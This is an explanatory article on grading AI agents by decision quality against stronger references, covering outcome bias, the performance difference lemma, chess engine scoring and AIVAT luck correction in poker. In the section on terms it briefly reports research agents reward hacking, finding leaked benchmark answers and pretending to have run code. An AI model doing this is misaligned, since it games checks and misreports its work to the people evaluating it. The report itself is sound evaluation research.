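# Grading AI agents on decision quality rather than outcomes when a stronger reference exists

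## Decisions, outcomes and references

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as moves in a game, steps in a proof or commands to a computer. Developers grade agents to compare them and to train them, since much of training consists of making well-graded behaviour more likely. One way to grade an agent is by its final outcome, such as whether it won the game or whether its program passed the tests. Another is to score each decision against a reference, which is something that decides better than the agent does, such as a chess engine, a search procedure or a stronger model.

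The two grades can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a poker player bets her last $100 against an opponent's $100, with an 80% chance of winning. The bet gains her $60 on average, but one time in five she loses everything. Anyone who grades by results will then penalize her for a decision she should make again.

### Outcome bias

People grade decisions partly by their outcomes, even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 medical cases and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each decision, from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients and otherwise relieves pain and adds five years of life. The students saw this case twice, well apart in the sequence, with a different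 outcome each time. Their average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

Another of their experiments closely resembles the poker hand. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel, and the raters know everything he knows. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, the rating still depended on how the gamble would have turned out. It was 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

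Twenty students is a small sample, but larger studies have found the same effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The physician's rating was 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, the ratings were 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. If its questionnaire lists the versions in the same order as its results, the operation that failed in this survey was also the safer one, with a 2% risk of death instead of 8%.

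People disagree about whether outcomes should count when judging a decision. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said they should not, but their ratings still showed the bias. Among online participants, only 44 took that view, and most of the rest thought the outcome should count.

Outside the laboratory, a result is often fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey name two situations in which this is so. In the first, the judge may not know what the decision maker knew, so a bad result suggests that the odds were bad. In the second, the same kind of decision comes up repeatedly and nobody knows the probabilities, as when someone draws cards from an unfamiliar deck and gradually learns what it contains. The experiments deliberately ruled out both situations, but both are common with AI agents. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), on testing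 the decisions of language models, is stricter and allows outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

Language models are prone to something similar. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the biases of models that act as judges, meaning that they may overlook a faulty step of reasoning and check only whether the final answer is right. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) measured how much luck affects what agents learn from their own results. In each of 256 invented workplace tasks, an agent could use either of two tools, one of which was clearly more reliable according to the log. A scripted earlier run used the better tool and failed by chance. A model wrote itself a lesson from that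 run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the full log before picking a tool. Across 11 models, agents picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the note in memory was irrelevant. Some of this may be reasonable caution, because the effect was about four times as large when the log did not include a statement that failures were independent. The effect stayed under ten percentage points in five of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. An instruction to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand lowered the overall rate to 7.5%.

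### Terms

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The notation π(a|s) means the probability that policy π takes action a in situation s. An outcome reward is a grade that depends only on how the whole task ended. A process score is a grade for a single decision or step, regardless of the final result.

Three further quantities come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines them in the usual way. The value V(s) is the expected final result from situation s if a stated policy plays on from there. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected final result if the agent first takes action a and the stated policy plays on after that. The advantage is the difference between them:

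```
A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)
```

The poker player's bet has a Q-value of $60, and folding has a Q-value of $0. For a policy that bets half the time and folds the other half, the value of the situation is $30, so betting has an advantage of $30 and folding has an advantage of −$30.

Decision loss compares the action with the best one available instead of with the policy's average:

```
loss(s, a) = max over a' of Q(s, a') − Q(s, a)
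```

According to the reference's Q-values, folding costs $60 in expected value and betting costs nothing, however the cards fall. Agreement is a cruder measure, the share of decisions on which the agent picks the same action as the reference. It ignores how much the agent loses on the other decisions.

Reward hacking means raising the measured grade without doing what the grade was meant to measure. Outcome rewards encourage it wherever a wrong method can produce a right answer. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) saw research agents find leaked benchmark answers on the web and pretend to run code that they had not run. They therefore wrote checklists of the steps an agent should take and had a language model grade agents against them. On a question about Formula One results, GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 on the checklist but got the answer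 wrong. GPT-4.1 got it right but scored 84, losing points for doing the arithmetic without a code tool. This kind of process score measures how closely an agent followed a procedure, so a high score does not guarantee good results. A score can only do that if it is in units of expected result.

### From single decisions to the final result

The guarantee for scores in those units is the performance difference lemma. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, are the usual source for it, though Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, credit Howard's work of 1960 as well. For a game with a fixed number of moves T it takes a simple form, which Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, sets as an exercise:

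```
J(agent) − J(ref) = E_agent[ A_ref(s_1, a_1) + ... + A_ref(s_T, a_T) ]
```

J is a policy's expected final result from the start. To get the right-hand side, we add up the reference policy's advantages for the agent's moves in each game, then average over the games the agent plays. To prove the equation, we write the agent's expected result as a sum over steps, then add and subtract the reference's value at each situation the agent reaches. All the values cancel except the one at the start, leaving an advantage at each step.

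If the reference policy is the best possible one, no action has a positive advantage, and each advantage is the decision loss with a minus sign. The agent's expected shortfall from perfect play therefore equals the sum of its expected decision losses. For example, if perfect play wins a game 70% of the time and the agent's first move has a Q-value of 0.62, that move has a loss of 0.08. Chance then leads, with equal probability, to a situation worth 0.80 or one worth 0.44. The agent plays perfectly in the better situation, but in the worse one it picks a move worth 0.34, a loss of 0.10. Its true winning chance is half of 0.80 plus half of 0.34, or 0.57, which is 0.13 below perfect play. Its expected losses, 0.08 plus half of 0.10, also add up to 0.13.

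When the values are correct, decision losses divide the expected outcome among individual decisions and remove the luck, so the two kinds of grade do not conflict. Each loss is calculated as if the reference played on after the move. A brilliant sacrifice that the agent does not know how to follow up therefore scores as a good move, and the losses appear at the later moves where the agent makes mistakes. This grading is fair over a whole game, but it can be bad advice on what this particular agent should play.

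The situations also have to be ones the agent reaches, because an agent could do well on a fixed set of textbook positions while regularly reaching positions that it handles badly. Kakade and Langford describe the reverse problem, in which an agent's own advantages can look small everywhere it goes, so that no improvement seems available, even though large gains lie in situations that a better policy would visit but the agent rarely does.

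The lemma adds up the sizes of an agent's errors, while an agreement rate only counts them. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 small scenarios in which a language model decides over three steps whether to rely on a partner, check its work or take over. They solved every scenario exactly, which gave them the true expected cost of each action. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose an optimal action in 93.2% of decisions and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 90.1%. But DeepSeek's errors were smaller, so its average decision loss was lower, at 1.19% of the gap between the best and worst action, compared with 3.72% for Gemini.

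In another of their scenarios, a bad decision leads to a good outcome, the reverse of the poker hand. An archive team can pay 0.30 to test a source, but the test reduces later expected losses by only 0.046. Six of the seven models paid for it. Gemini's test succeeded and it made the best choice at every later step, so checking only the final outcome would not have revealed the mistake.

All of this assumes the reference's values are right. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) proves a more general version of the lemma that holds for any value function, including a wrong one. If each step's score is the change in estimated value, and the last step uses the real result, the scores add up to the real result minus the opening estimate. A wrong estimate in the middle moves credit between neighbouring decisions. If the reference undervalues a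 situation by 0.2, the move into it scores 0.2 too low and the move out of it scores 0.2 too high. Decision loss lacks this safeguard because both of its terms come from the reference and neither uses the real result.

### Kinds of reference

References differ in where their advantage over the agent comes from.

- An exact solution. Chess endgame tables hold the result under perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. Chu and Huang's solved scenarios are of this kind too.
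- An engine with search, such as Stockfish in chess, which examines millions of continuations before it settles on a value for a move.
- A larger model. In distillation, as Viano and colleagues describe it, a smaller language model learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs.
- The same model with more computing time. A game-playing network can pick a move at a glance or after a long tree search, and the second choice can serve to grade the first. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites tree search as a notable case in which looking several steps ahead does conspicuously better than looking one step ahead.
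- The same model with extra information, for example a copy that has read the correct answer before it scores an attempt. A solver can play this part as well. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) an agent has to plan from incomplete records and ask a person for what is missing, while a solver that knows all the facts computes how much worse the agent's plan is than the best one.
- A human expert. Robots learn to handle objects from people's demonstrations. An expert usually supplies an action without a value, and then agreement is all that anyone can compute.

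Many tasks have no reference at all. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* reports that its researchers could not credibly produce a key of correct choices under realistic conditions. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, consider a coding agent that changes a live product to raise user engagement. No one directly observes whether a given change helped across the whole population of users, so they estimate the agent's share of correct decisions from noisy experiments and put statistical bounds around it. This method still grades outcomes, one decision at a time, and it needs a lot of data.

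### Noise against a fixed error

How much data can be worked out for a simple case. In some situation action A wins 60% of games and action B wins 50%, with the same policy playing on after either. A grader who has only outcomes plays each action many times and compares the win rates. After one game with each, A comes out ahead 30% of the time and B 20%, and otherwise they tie. The usual standard for telling two rates apart is a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference, and detects the real difference 80% of the time. The number of games it needs for each action is

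```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.10² ≈ 385
```

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the constants that go with the 5% and the 80%. The requirement grows with the inverse square of the gap, as it does in Kakade and Langford's own sampling bounds. If A won 55% of games, the test would need about 1,560 per action.

If a reference has correct values, consulting it once is enough to learn that A is worth 0.60 and the alternative 0.50. If its estimate of the difference is off by 0.05, it puts A ahead by 0.15 or by only 0.05, and consulting it again gives the same error. The error in the outcome estimate, however, shrinks as n grows. Its typical size is the square root of 0.49/n, which falls to 0.05 at n = 196.

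| Games per action | Typical error from outcomes | Error of the reference | Chance that outcomes put B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.10 | 0.05 | about 14% |
| 196 | 0.05 | 0.05 | about 2% |
| 385 | 0.036 | 0.05 | under 1% |
| 4,900 | 0.01 | 0.05 | practically nil |

Beyond about 196 games per action, outcomes give a more accurate estimate of A's advantage than the reference does. This threshold is higher for a more accurate reference, and reaches 4,900 games per action for one that is off by only 0.01.

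An error of 0.05 cannot reverse a gap of 0.10, so the reference in this example still ranks A above B, which may be all the grader needs to know. If the error were 0.15 in the wrong direction, the reference would rank B above A, and an agent that learned from it would choose B however long it trained. Playing 385 games with each action would very probably reveal the mistake.

The arithmetic also favors outcome grading because it assumes the grader can replay the same situation hundreds of times. An agent at work may meet a situation only once, during a task with fifty other decisions and a single result at the end. The reference can score each of those decisions, but whether to trust the scores depends on what it measures, which may be the chance of winning, the habits of a stronger player or the plausibility of a line of reasoning. It also depends on what happens to the reference's errors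 once an agent starts to learn from the scores.

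## Scoring moves with game engines

A chess engine such as Stockfish can score every move of a game within minutes. For each move, it searches ahead from the position before the move, to a set depth, for the best play by both sides. This search gives the best move and a value for the position it leads to. The engine then values the position after the player's actual move, and the difference between the two values is how much that move lost.

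Engines give these values in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 is an advantage of roughly one pawn. In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) used Stockfish 8 to score more than 100,000 moves by professional players. In one position, the engine's best move for Black was knight to b4, which left White 95 centipawns ahead. Black captured on b2 with the queen instead, which raised White's advantage to 114, so the capture lost 19 centipawns. Averaging these losses over a game gives the player's average centipawn loss. Researchers usually leave out the opening, where players repeat moves they have already studied. Strittmatter and colleagues dropped each player's first fifteen moves.

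### From centipawns to winning chances

Centipawn loss is decision loss measured in pawns instead of expected results, and that makes its average misleading. Lichess, a free chess website, gives the example of a player who loses 300 centipawns. In a level position this is a major blunder, but in a game that is already won or lost it changes almost nothing. Lichess therefore converts each value into a winning chance:

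```
Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)
```

A player who loses 100 centipawns from a level position drops from 50% to 40.9%, or about 9 percentage points. A player who is 900 centipawns ahead and loses 100 drops from 96.5% to 95.0%, or about 1.5 points.

| Value before | Value after | Win% before | Win% after | Cost in points | Lichess accuracy of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
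| 0 | −100 | 50.0 | 40.9 | 9.1 | 66% |
| +300 | +200 | 75.1 | 67.6 | 7.5 | 71% |
| +900 | +800 | 96.5 | 95.0 | 1.5 | 94% |
| −600 | −700 | 9.9 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 88% |

Lichess bases its winning chances on games between players rated around 2300, who are strong amateurs. The same advantage is worth more between engines. A forum post, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, cites Stockfish's documentation, where +100 means about a 50% chance of winning, almost a 50% chance of a draw and hardly any chance of losing. If a draw counts as half a win, the expected score is about 75%, compared with 59% on the Lichess curve. The two figures differ because they assume different players for the rest of the game, and neither kind of player is much like a language model.

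The last column of the table comes from a second Lichess formula, which turns the drop in Win% into an accuracy score for the move:

```
Accuracy% = 103.1668 × exp(−0.04354 × drop in Win%) − 3.1669
```

For a whole game, Lichess averages two means of these scores, one of which gives more weight to volatile stretches of play. It tuned the result to match what players expect of an accuracy score, which suits a website but means the score is no longer in units of expected result. For comparing two agents, it is better to add up the drops in Win%, which estimate how much of the result each agent gave away. Averaging per move also inflates the scores for games with long, lopsided endgames, where nearly every move is harmless.

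### Ranking the world champions

In *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* (2006), Guid and Bratko used engine scores to compare players who never met. They ran the engine Crafty on the title matches of fourteen world champions, covering 1,397 games and more than 37,000 positions. They started at move 12 and searched 12 plies ahead, where a ply is a move by one side. They excluded any move where both the played move and the best move had values outside the range from −2 to +2 pawns. They argued that a player who is winning easily often chooses a safe move over the best one, and that a player who is losing may choose an objectively worse move because it gives a fallible opponent more chances to go wrong.

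Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss, at 0.101 pawns per move. Kramnik followed with 0.106, Karpov with 0.128 and Kasparov with 0.129. Steinitz, the first champion, had the highest, at 0.230. The difference between two opponents' average losses in a game had a correlation of 0.89 with the outcome.

Capablanca, however, had the easiest positions. To measure difficulty, Guid and Bratko had Crafty search each position at increasing depths, from 2 to 12 plies. Each time the best move changed, they added the difference in value between the new best move and the second best. A position therefore scores high if deeper searches keep changing the best move and the new choice is much better than the second best. Capablanca's positions averaged 0.275, the lowest of the fourteen champions, and Steinitz's averaged 0.410, the highest. When Guid and Bratko estimated how each champion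 would have done on an equal mix of positions, Kramnik moved ahead of Capablanca (0.105 against 0.111, where lower is better), and Steinitz stayed last.

Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that Crafty was weaker than the players it graded. He pointed out that the method would rank Crafty itself first and would tend to mark stronger engines down for disagreeing with it. He thought the method measured which champion played most like Crafty. He also found that it penalized some good moves. At 12 plies, Crafty scored a crushing bishop move by Kasparov against Short as an error of more than two pawns and did not rank it among its twenty best moves.

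Bratko and Guid's reply, printed with Riis's article, was that a weak grader can still rank stronger players correctly. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability p, the engine finds it with probability q, and each position has n inferior moves that are equally tempting. The engine credits the player when both find the best move, or when both make the same mistake:

```
credited share = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / n
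```

If the engine finds the best move 70% of the time (q = 0.7) and each position has ten inferior moves (n = 10), players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time get credit for 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9% of their moves. These figures are far too low, but they rank the players correctly. The formula preserves the order whenever q is above 1/(n + 1), so with ten inferior moves, an engine that finds the best move one time in ten is enough to rank the players correctly. A weaker engine above that threshold narrows the gaps between scores, so the grader needs more positions to detect them.

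This argument holds only if the engine's mistakes are independent of the player's. A player who finds the best move 70% of the time and makes the engine's mistakes on the rest would score 100% against the engine, well ahead of the player who is right 90% of the time. Riis's point about Crafty ranking itself first is an example of this. Past human champions had not learned from Crafty, so independence was a fair approximation for them, though less so for players whose style suited Crafty. Independence is a poor assumption for an agent trained on the engine that grades it.

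Guid and Bratko later tested the ranking in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* by repeating the analysis with three stronger engines, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, and with searches as shallow as 2 plies. Capablanca ranked above Euwe, and Euwe above Steinitz, with every engine at every depth. The order of champions with similar scores was less stable. Crafty ranked Karpov above Kasparov at every depth, while Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov above Karpov and rated Fischer much higher than Crafty had. The size of the losses also varied between engines. For one position from a 1914 game between Lasker and Capablanca, ten programs searching 12 plies gave values from +0.20 to −0.35. An average loss therefore means little without the name of the engine and its search depth, and comparing two agents requires the same grader at the same settings.

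These tests are evidence against the claim that the ranking was an accident of Crafty's style, at least for the large gaps. They don't show that Crafty was right about individual moves, such as Kasparov's bishop move, because a weak engine is usable only when its scores are averaged over thousands of positions. Strittmatter and colleagues' study shows that a single disagreement with an engine of equal strength proves little. They weakened Stockfish to roughly grandmaster level, gave it the same positions as their players and scored both sets of moves with a much stronger version. The players and the weakened engine did equally well on 60% of moves. On the rest, the players sometimes did worse and sometimes better. When players in worse positions chose a different move from the weakened engine, theirs tended to be better.

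### Ratings from moves

In 2011, Regan and Haworth, in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, went beyond ranking and tried to derive a player's rating from moves alone. The usual Elo rating depends only on results, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. Regan and Haworth ran engines to high depth, so that the reference would be well ahead of the best humans, and then modelled how likely a player is to choose each move. If the best move has probability p₀ and another move is worse by δ, the formula in the slides for *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* gives the other move's probability as

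```
p = p₀ ^ exp((δ / s)^c)
```

The parameter s stands for sensitivity and c for consistency. A player with a small s can tell moves apart even when their values are close. If the best move has a 50% chance of being chosen and another move is worse by s, the player chooses the other move about 15% of the time. A higher c makes large errors rarer relative to small ones. In the same example, a player with c at 0.5 chooses a move that is worse by 4s about 0.6% of the time, while a player with c at 1 almost never does.

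Regan and Haworth fitted the two parameters to large sets of tournament games at different Elo levels and found that the parameters changed smoothly with rating. They also found that a given rating stood for closely similar quality of play in different periods, so there had been little or no rating inflation. Game results alone could not have shown this, because a rating based on results compares players only with their opponents at the time.

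A game's moves also carry more information than its result. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (Zhou, Fu and Yang, 2026) adds a correction to Elo based on how a player's centipawn losses compare with those expected at the player's current rating. The corrected ratings reflected changes in skill sooner than ordinary Elo ratings did.

Backgammon players use a similar measure, the error rate, which is the average expected result a player gives up per decision. Backgammon engines choose moves by their chance of winning, as Ismail (2022) notes in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, so their scores need no conversion from pawns. This measure is especially useful in backgammon because a good player often loses a short match to lucky rolls. The engine averages over the rolls still to come, so a lucky roll after a bad move does not improve the move's score.

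### Scoring language models

Researchers now grade language models the same way. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 models each play 30 games as Black against an opponent that moved at random. The models could ask for the board and the list of legal moves before choosing a move. The strongest models also played Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable skill. Its lowest level has an Elo of about 250, and each further level adds about 125. OpenAI's o3, at low reasoning effort, reached an Elo of 758.

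The game results alone were a poor measure of how well most of the models played chess, because the models without special training for reasoning lost 72% of their games by failing to produce a valid action and won fewer than 1%. Kolasani and colleagues therefore also scored individual moves with Stockfish and the Lichess conversion. They counted a drop of at least 30 points in Win% as a blunder, 20 to 30 as a mistake, and 10 to 20 as an inaccuracy.

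| Share of moves | o4-mini (medium effort) | o4-mini (low effort) | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine's best move | 19.5% | 10.8% | 4.1% |
| Inaccuracies | 4.0% | 5.5% | 13.4% |
| Mistakes | 1.1% | 3.5% | 8.7% |
| Blunders | 4.2% | 11.2% | 31.3% |

The thresholds are lenient. A move that loses 300 centipawns from a level position loses 25 points and counts here as a mistake, though Lichess describes such a loss as a major blunder. Kolasani and colleagues also warn that the figures can depend on Stockfish's settings. Still, the table shows that a model can often disagree with the engine without losing much. At medium effort, o4-mini chose the engine's best move less than a fifth of the time, but only 9.3% of its moves lost 10 points or more. The remaining 71% differed from the engine's choice but lost fewer than 10 points.

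A language model cannot simply replace the engine as the reference. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, asked models to comment on chess moves and compared their verdicts with those of Stockfish 14.1 at a depth of 18. They left out borderline moves because the engine's labels for them are unreliable. On a scale where 100 means catching every bad move with no false alarms, GPT-5.4 scored 12.5 without chess tools and 97.6 with them. The improvement came from reading the engine's output, so a second model that grades chess from its own judgement would mostly add noise.

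Outside chess, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from five text-based environments with a reference action in every state. Jev is a commercial model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. The reference action applies to the state Jev has reached, so grading continues after a mistake takes Jev off the path the reference would have taken.

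The blackjack results show most clearly that a reference can separate policies with the same win rate. Jev and a crude policy that never risks going over 21 each won 42.6% of 5,000 hands, while the optimal policy won 44.0%. By the standard test for comparing two rates, it would take about 19,600 hands with each policy to tell even 42.6% from 44.0% reliably. Judged by the exact action values, Jev chose the optimal action in 90.0% of decisions and gave up 0.010 in expected return per decision, while the crude policy chose it in 68.6% and gave up 0.047.

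In BabyAI-Text, an agent follows instructions such as "go to the grey ball" on a grid. Jev matched the reference on 52% of first steps but on only 7% of steps from the seventh onward. It kept walking into objects and walls, even when its last three observations were identical. A test that graded only starting positions, and not those Jev reached after making mistakes, would have missed this failure. The average over all steps, 8.6%, overstates the failure because it counts getting stuck again at every step until time runs out.

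### What the scores miss

When several actions are equally good, agreement with the reference is only a lower bound on the quality of play. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played as text games, Jev matched the reference on 17.9% of steps but finished 35.1% of the tasks. Part of the mismatch arose because the reference searched for objects in a fixed order, which an agent has no reason to copy. Deußer and colleagues also found that one of their solvers could produce different winning plans on macOS and on Linux. The problem disappears if the grader accepts every optimal action, as it did in FrozenLake, a game of crossing slippery ice without falling into holes. Jev's agreement with the optimal policy there was barely higher than that of a player moving at random (29.9% of moves against 28.0%), even though Jev reached the goal twice as often (13.4% of games against 6.6%).

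Decision loss handles ties correctly, since an equally good move loses nothing, but it shrinks towards zero in positions that are already lost. On the Lichess curve, a player who is 230 centipawns behind has a 30% winning chance, and if she falls further behind, none of her moves can count as a blunder by Kolasani and colleagues' definition. An agent that ruins its position by move 10 and plays badly for another 60 moves will have a low average loss over those 60. That average correctly reflects that the early moves lost the game, but it is a poor measure of the agent's skill. Comparing agents on positions that are still open, as Guid and Bratko did with their cut-off, addresses this. Winning positions also hide errors. Against a random opponent, a model that is soon far ahead can make many weak moves without a large drop in Win%.

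Harder positions, by contrast, make scores worse. The champions in Guid and Bratko's study made larger errors as their positions became more complex, and players partly choose how complex their games are. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* notes that a quiet player is likely to score better than a tactician who steers the game into difficult positions because the opponent is more likely to go wrong there. An engine's evaluation doesn't account for how hard a move is to find. The surest correction is to give all agents the same positions, though this loses the advantage of grading them on positions that arise from their own play.

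Difficult positions can also mislead the grader. The slides for *Skill and Prediction and Cheating at Chess* include a position from the 2008 world championship match in which White could capture a pawn or piece on d4 with a knight. The engine Toga II valued the capture at about +1 and ranked it first up to a depth of 15. At a depth of 16, the value fell to −1.27, and the engine soon found a bishop move worth −0.14. A grader who stopped the search at depth 15 would have recorded no loss for the capture, instead of the loss of more than a pawn found by searching one ply deeper.

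The engine's value also assumes that the opponent plays well. In Ismail's analysis of elite games, Fischer gave up more expected points per game than Carlsen, 0.75 against 0.66. Yet the two tied on a broader score that includes results, which Ismail attributes to Fischer's opponents making more errors. Riis argued that in a drawn position no drawing move is objectively better than another, and that the best choice depends on which mistakes the opponent is likely to make. An engine can also underrate a player stronger than itself. The best engines in Ismail's data had negative losses because the grading engines rated positions higher after their moves than before.

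The same assumption applies to the agent's own later moves. Suppose an engine gives a sacrifice a 70% winning chance and a quiet move 65%, but the agent cannot follow up the sacrifice and wins only 50% of games after it, compared with 62% after the quiet move. The engine scores the quiet move as a 5-point loss, even though it is 12 points better for this agent. Over a complete game, the quiet move still has the lower total loss, at 8 points against 20, because the agent's later errors lose only 3 points after the quiet move and 20 after the sacrifice. But a developer who corrects the agent one move at a time will teach it to choose the sacrifice.

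## Removing luck from poker results with a reference

An evaluator can replace a game's result with engine scores of its moves, or keep the result and use a reference only to remove luck from it. Researchers developed the second method for poker, where results are extremely noisy.

They usually study heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of the game in which a player can bet all their chips at any time. They count winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two compulsory bets that open each hand, and give them per hundred hands (bb/100). Strong professionals win about 5 bb/100, according to Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. But when Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, had a program play a million hands against itself, the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of 13 big blinds. To detect an edge of 0.05 big blinds per hand,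 the usual test (5% false alarms, 80% chance of detection) needs

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 13² / 0.05² ≈ 530,000 hands
```

Few matches are nearly that long. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against Claudico, then a leading poker program. They won by more than 9 bb/100, which professionals consider a huge margin, but the result's statistical significance was only borderline. Language models play faster than people, but running them costs money. Provost and colleagues paid $1,915 for GPT-5.4 to play 5,000 hands. At that rate, 530,000 hands would cost about $200,000.

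### How the correction works

Luck in a poker hand comes from the cards, the agent's own random choices and the opponent's choices. Good players randomize because an opponent can learn to predict what a player holds if that player always bets the same hands. A program that bluffs 30% of the time with a certain hand is unlucky if it happens to bluff when the opponent holds aces. The evaluator knows the odds of every card, and often knows the probabilities with which a program chose its actions.

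Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, showed how to use known probabilities to reduce noise without biasing the estimate, even if the evaluator is wrong about how the other players behave. Burch and colleagues extended the idea to the agent's actions and called their method AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool. In simplified form, the corrected result Y of a hand is

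```
Y = X + Σ_k [ Σ_a p_k(a) × v_k(a) − v_k(a_k) ]
```

X is the actual result. The index k runs over every card and every action whose probabilities the evaluator knows. At each of these points, p_k(a) is the probability of outcome a, v_k(a) is the reference's value for the situation after a, and a_k is the outcome that occurred. The evaluator adds the reference's average value over all possible outcomes and subtracts its value for a_k. The bracket is negative after a lucky card and positive after an unlucky one.

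The mean of Y is correct whatever values the reference gives. Because a_k takes each outcome a with probability p_k(a), the average of v_k(a_k) over many hands equals the sum before it in the bracket, so every bracket averages zero. Statisticians call such a correction a control variate, and potential-based shaping uses a similar cancellation in training.

The player in the earlier example bets her last 100 chips with an 80% chance of winning, so her result is either +100 or −100. An exact reference assigns the same values to the win and the loss, and their average, weighted by probability, is +60. The corrected result is 100 + 60 − 100 = 60 after a win and −100 + 60 + 100 = 60 after a loss, so the correction removes all of the luck.

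Suppose the reference wrongly values the win at +80 and the loss at −50. Its average for the bet is 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 50 = 54. A win becomes 100 + 54 − 80 = 74, and a loss becomes −100 + 54 + 50 = 4. Neither figure equals the bet's true expected value of 60, but their weighted average does, since 0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 4 = 60.

| Reference's values (win, loss) | Corrected win | Corrected loss | Mean | Standard deviation |
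|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +100 | −100 | 60 | 80 |
| +100, −100 (exact) | +60 | +60 | 60 | 0 |
| +80, −50 (wrong) | +74 | +4 | 60 | 28 |
| −100, +100 (reversed) | +140 | −260 | 60 | 160 |

The wrong reference still reduces the standard deviation from 80 to 28, so the evaluator needs about an eighth as many hands for the same precision. A reference that has the values backwards doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the number of hands needed. In both cases, the reference's error reduces precision but doesn't cause bias.

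The probabilities, unlike the values, have to be right. If the player's real chance of winning is 70% but the evaluator enters 80%, then with exact values a win and a loss are both adjusted to +60, although the bet gains only 40 on average. Playing more hands will not reveal this mistake.

An agent's expected score equals its true expected winnings, so the agent cannot raise that score by playing moves that the reference overvalues. Burch and colleagues give this as a reason for insisting on an unbiased method.

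The full version of AIVAT also averages over the hands the agent could have held. The opponent can't see the agent's cards, so it would have acted the same way if the agent had made the same bets with a different hand. An evaluator who knows the agent's complete strategy can work out what each possible hand would have won, then weight that result by how likely the agent was to hold that hand and bet the same way.

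### How many hands it saves

Burch and colleagues took their reference values from a simplified version of the game that did not distinguish between most card situations. Even so, AIVAT reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of ten.

| What the evaluator corrects for | Standard deviation per hand, in big blinds | Hands needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.0 | 100% |
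| Cards only | 10.6 | 67% |
| Cards, with averaging over the agent's possible hands and game-ending actions | 8.0 | 38% |
| The above and the agent's other actions (AIVAT) | 4.0 | 10% |

More accurate values remove more of the luck from results. In Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker, Burch and colleagues could compute nearly exact values for a program playing itself, and the standard deviation fell by 99.8%. When the same program faced an opponent that called or raised at random, the values fitted the play less well and the standard deviation fell by 75%. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT also worked better with DeepStack, a stronger poker program, than with the small agent in its own test.

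The best-known use of AIVAT is the evaluation of Pluribus, a program for six-player poker. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days in 2019, each day against five professionals from a pool of 13. Its raw result was a loss of 7.0 bb/100, with a standard error of 8.8. After the AIVAT correction, the result was a gain of 4.8 bb/100, with a standard error of 2.5, and Brown and Sandholm concluded that Pluribus was stronger than the professionals. Getting the same precision from raw results would have taken about 124,000 hands, or five months at the same pace.

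The evidence from this match alone is fairly modest. The one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.028, but a two-sided 95% confidence interval just includes zero. A second experiment also supports the conclusion. Two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost 3.2 bb/100 on average, with a standard error of 1.5.

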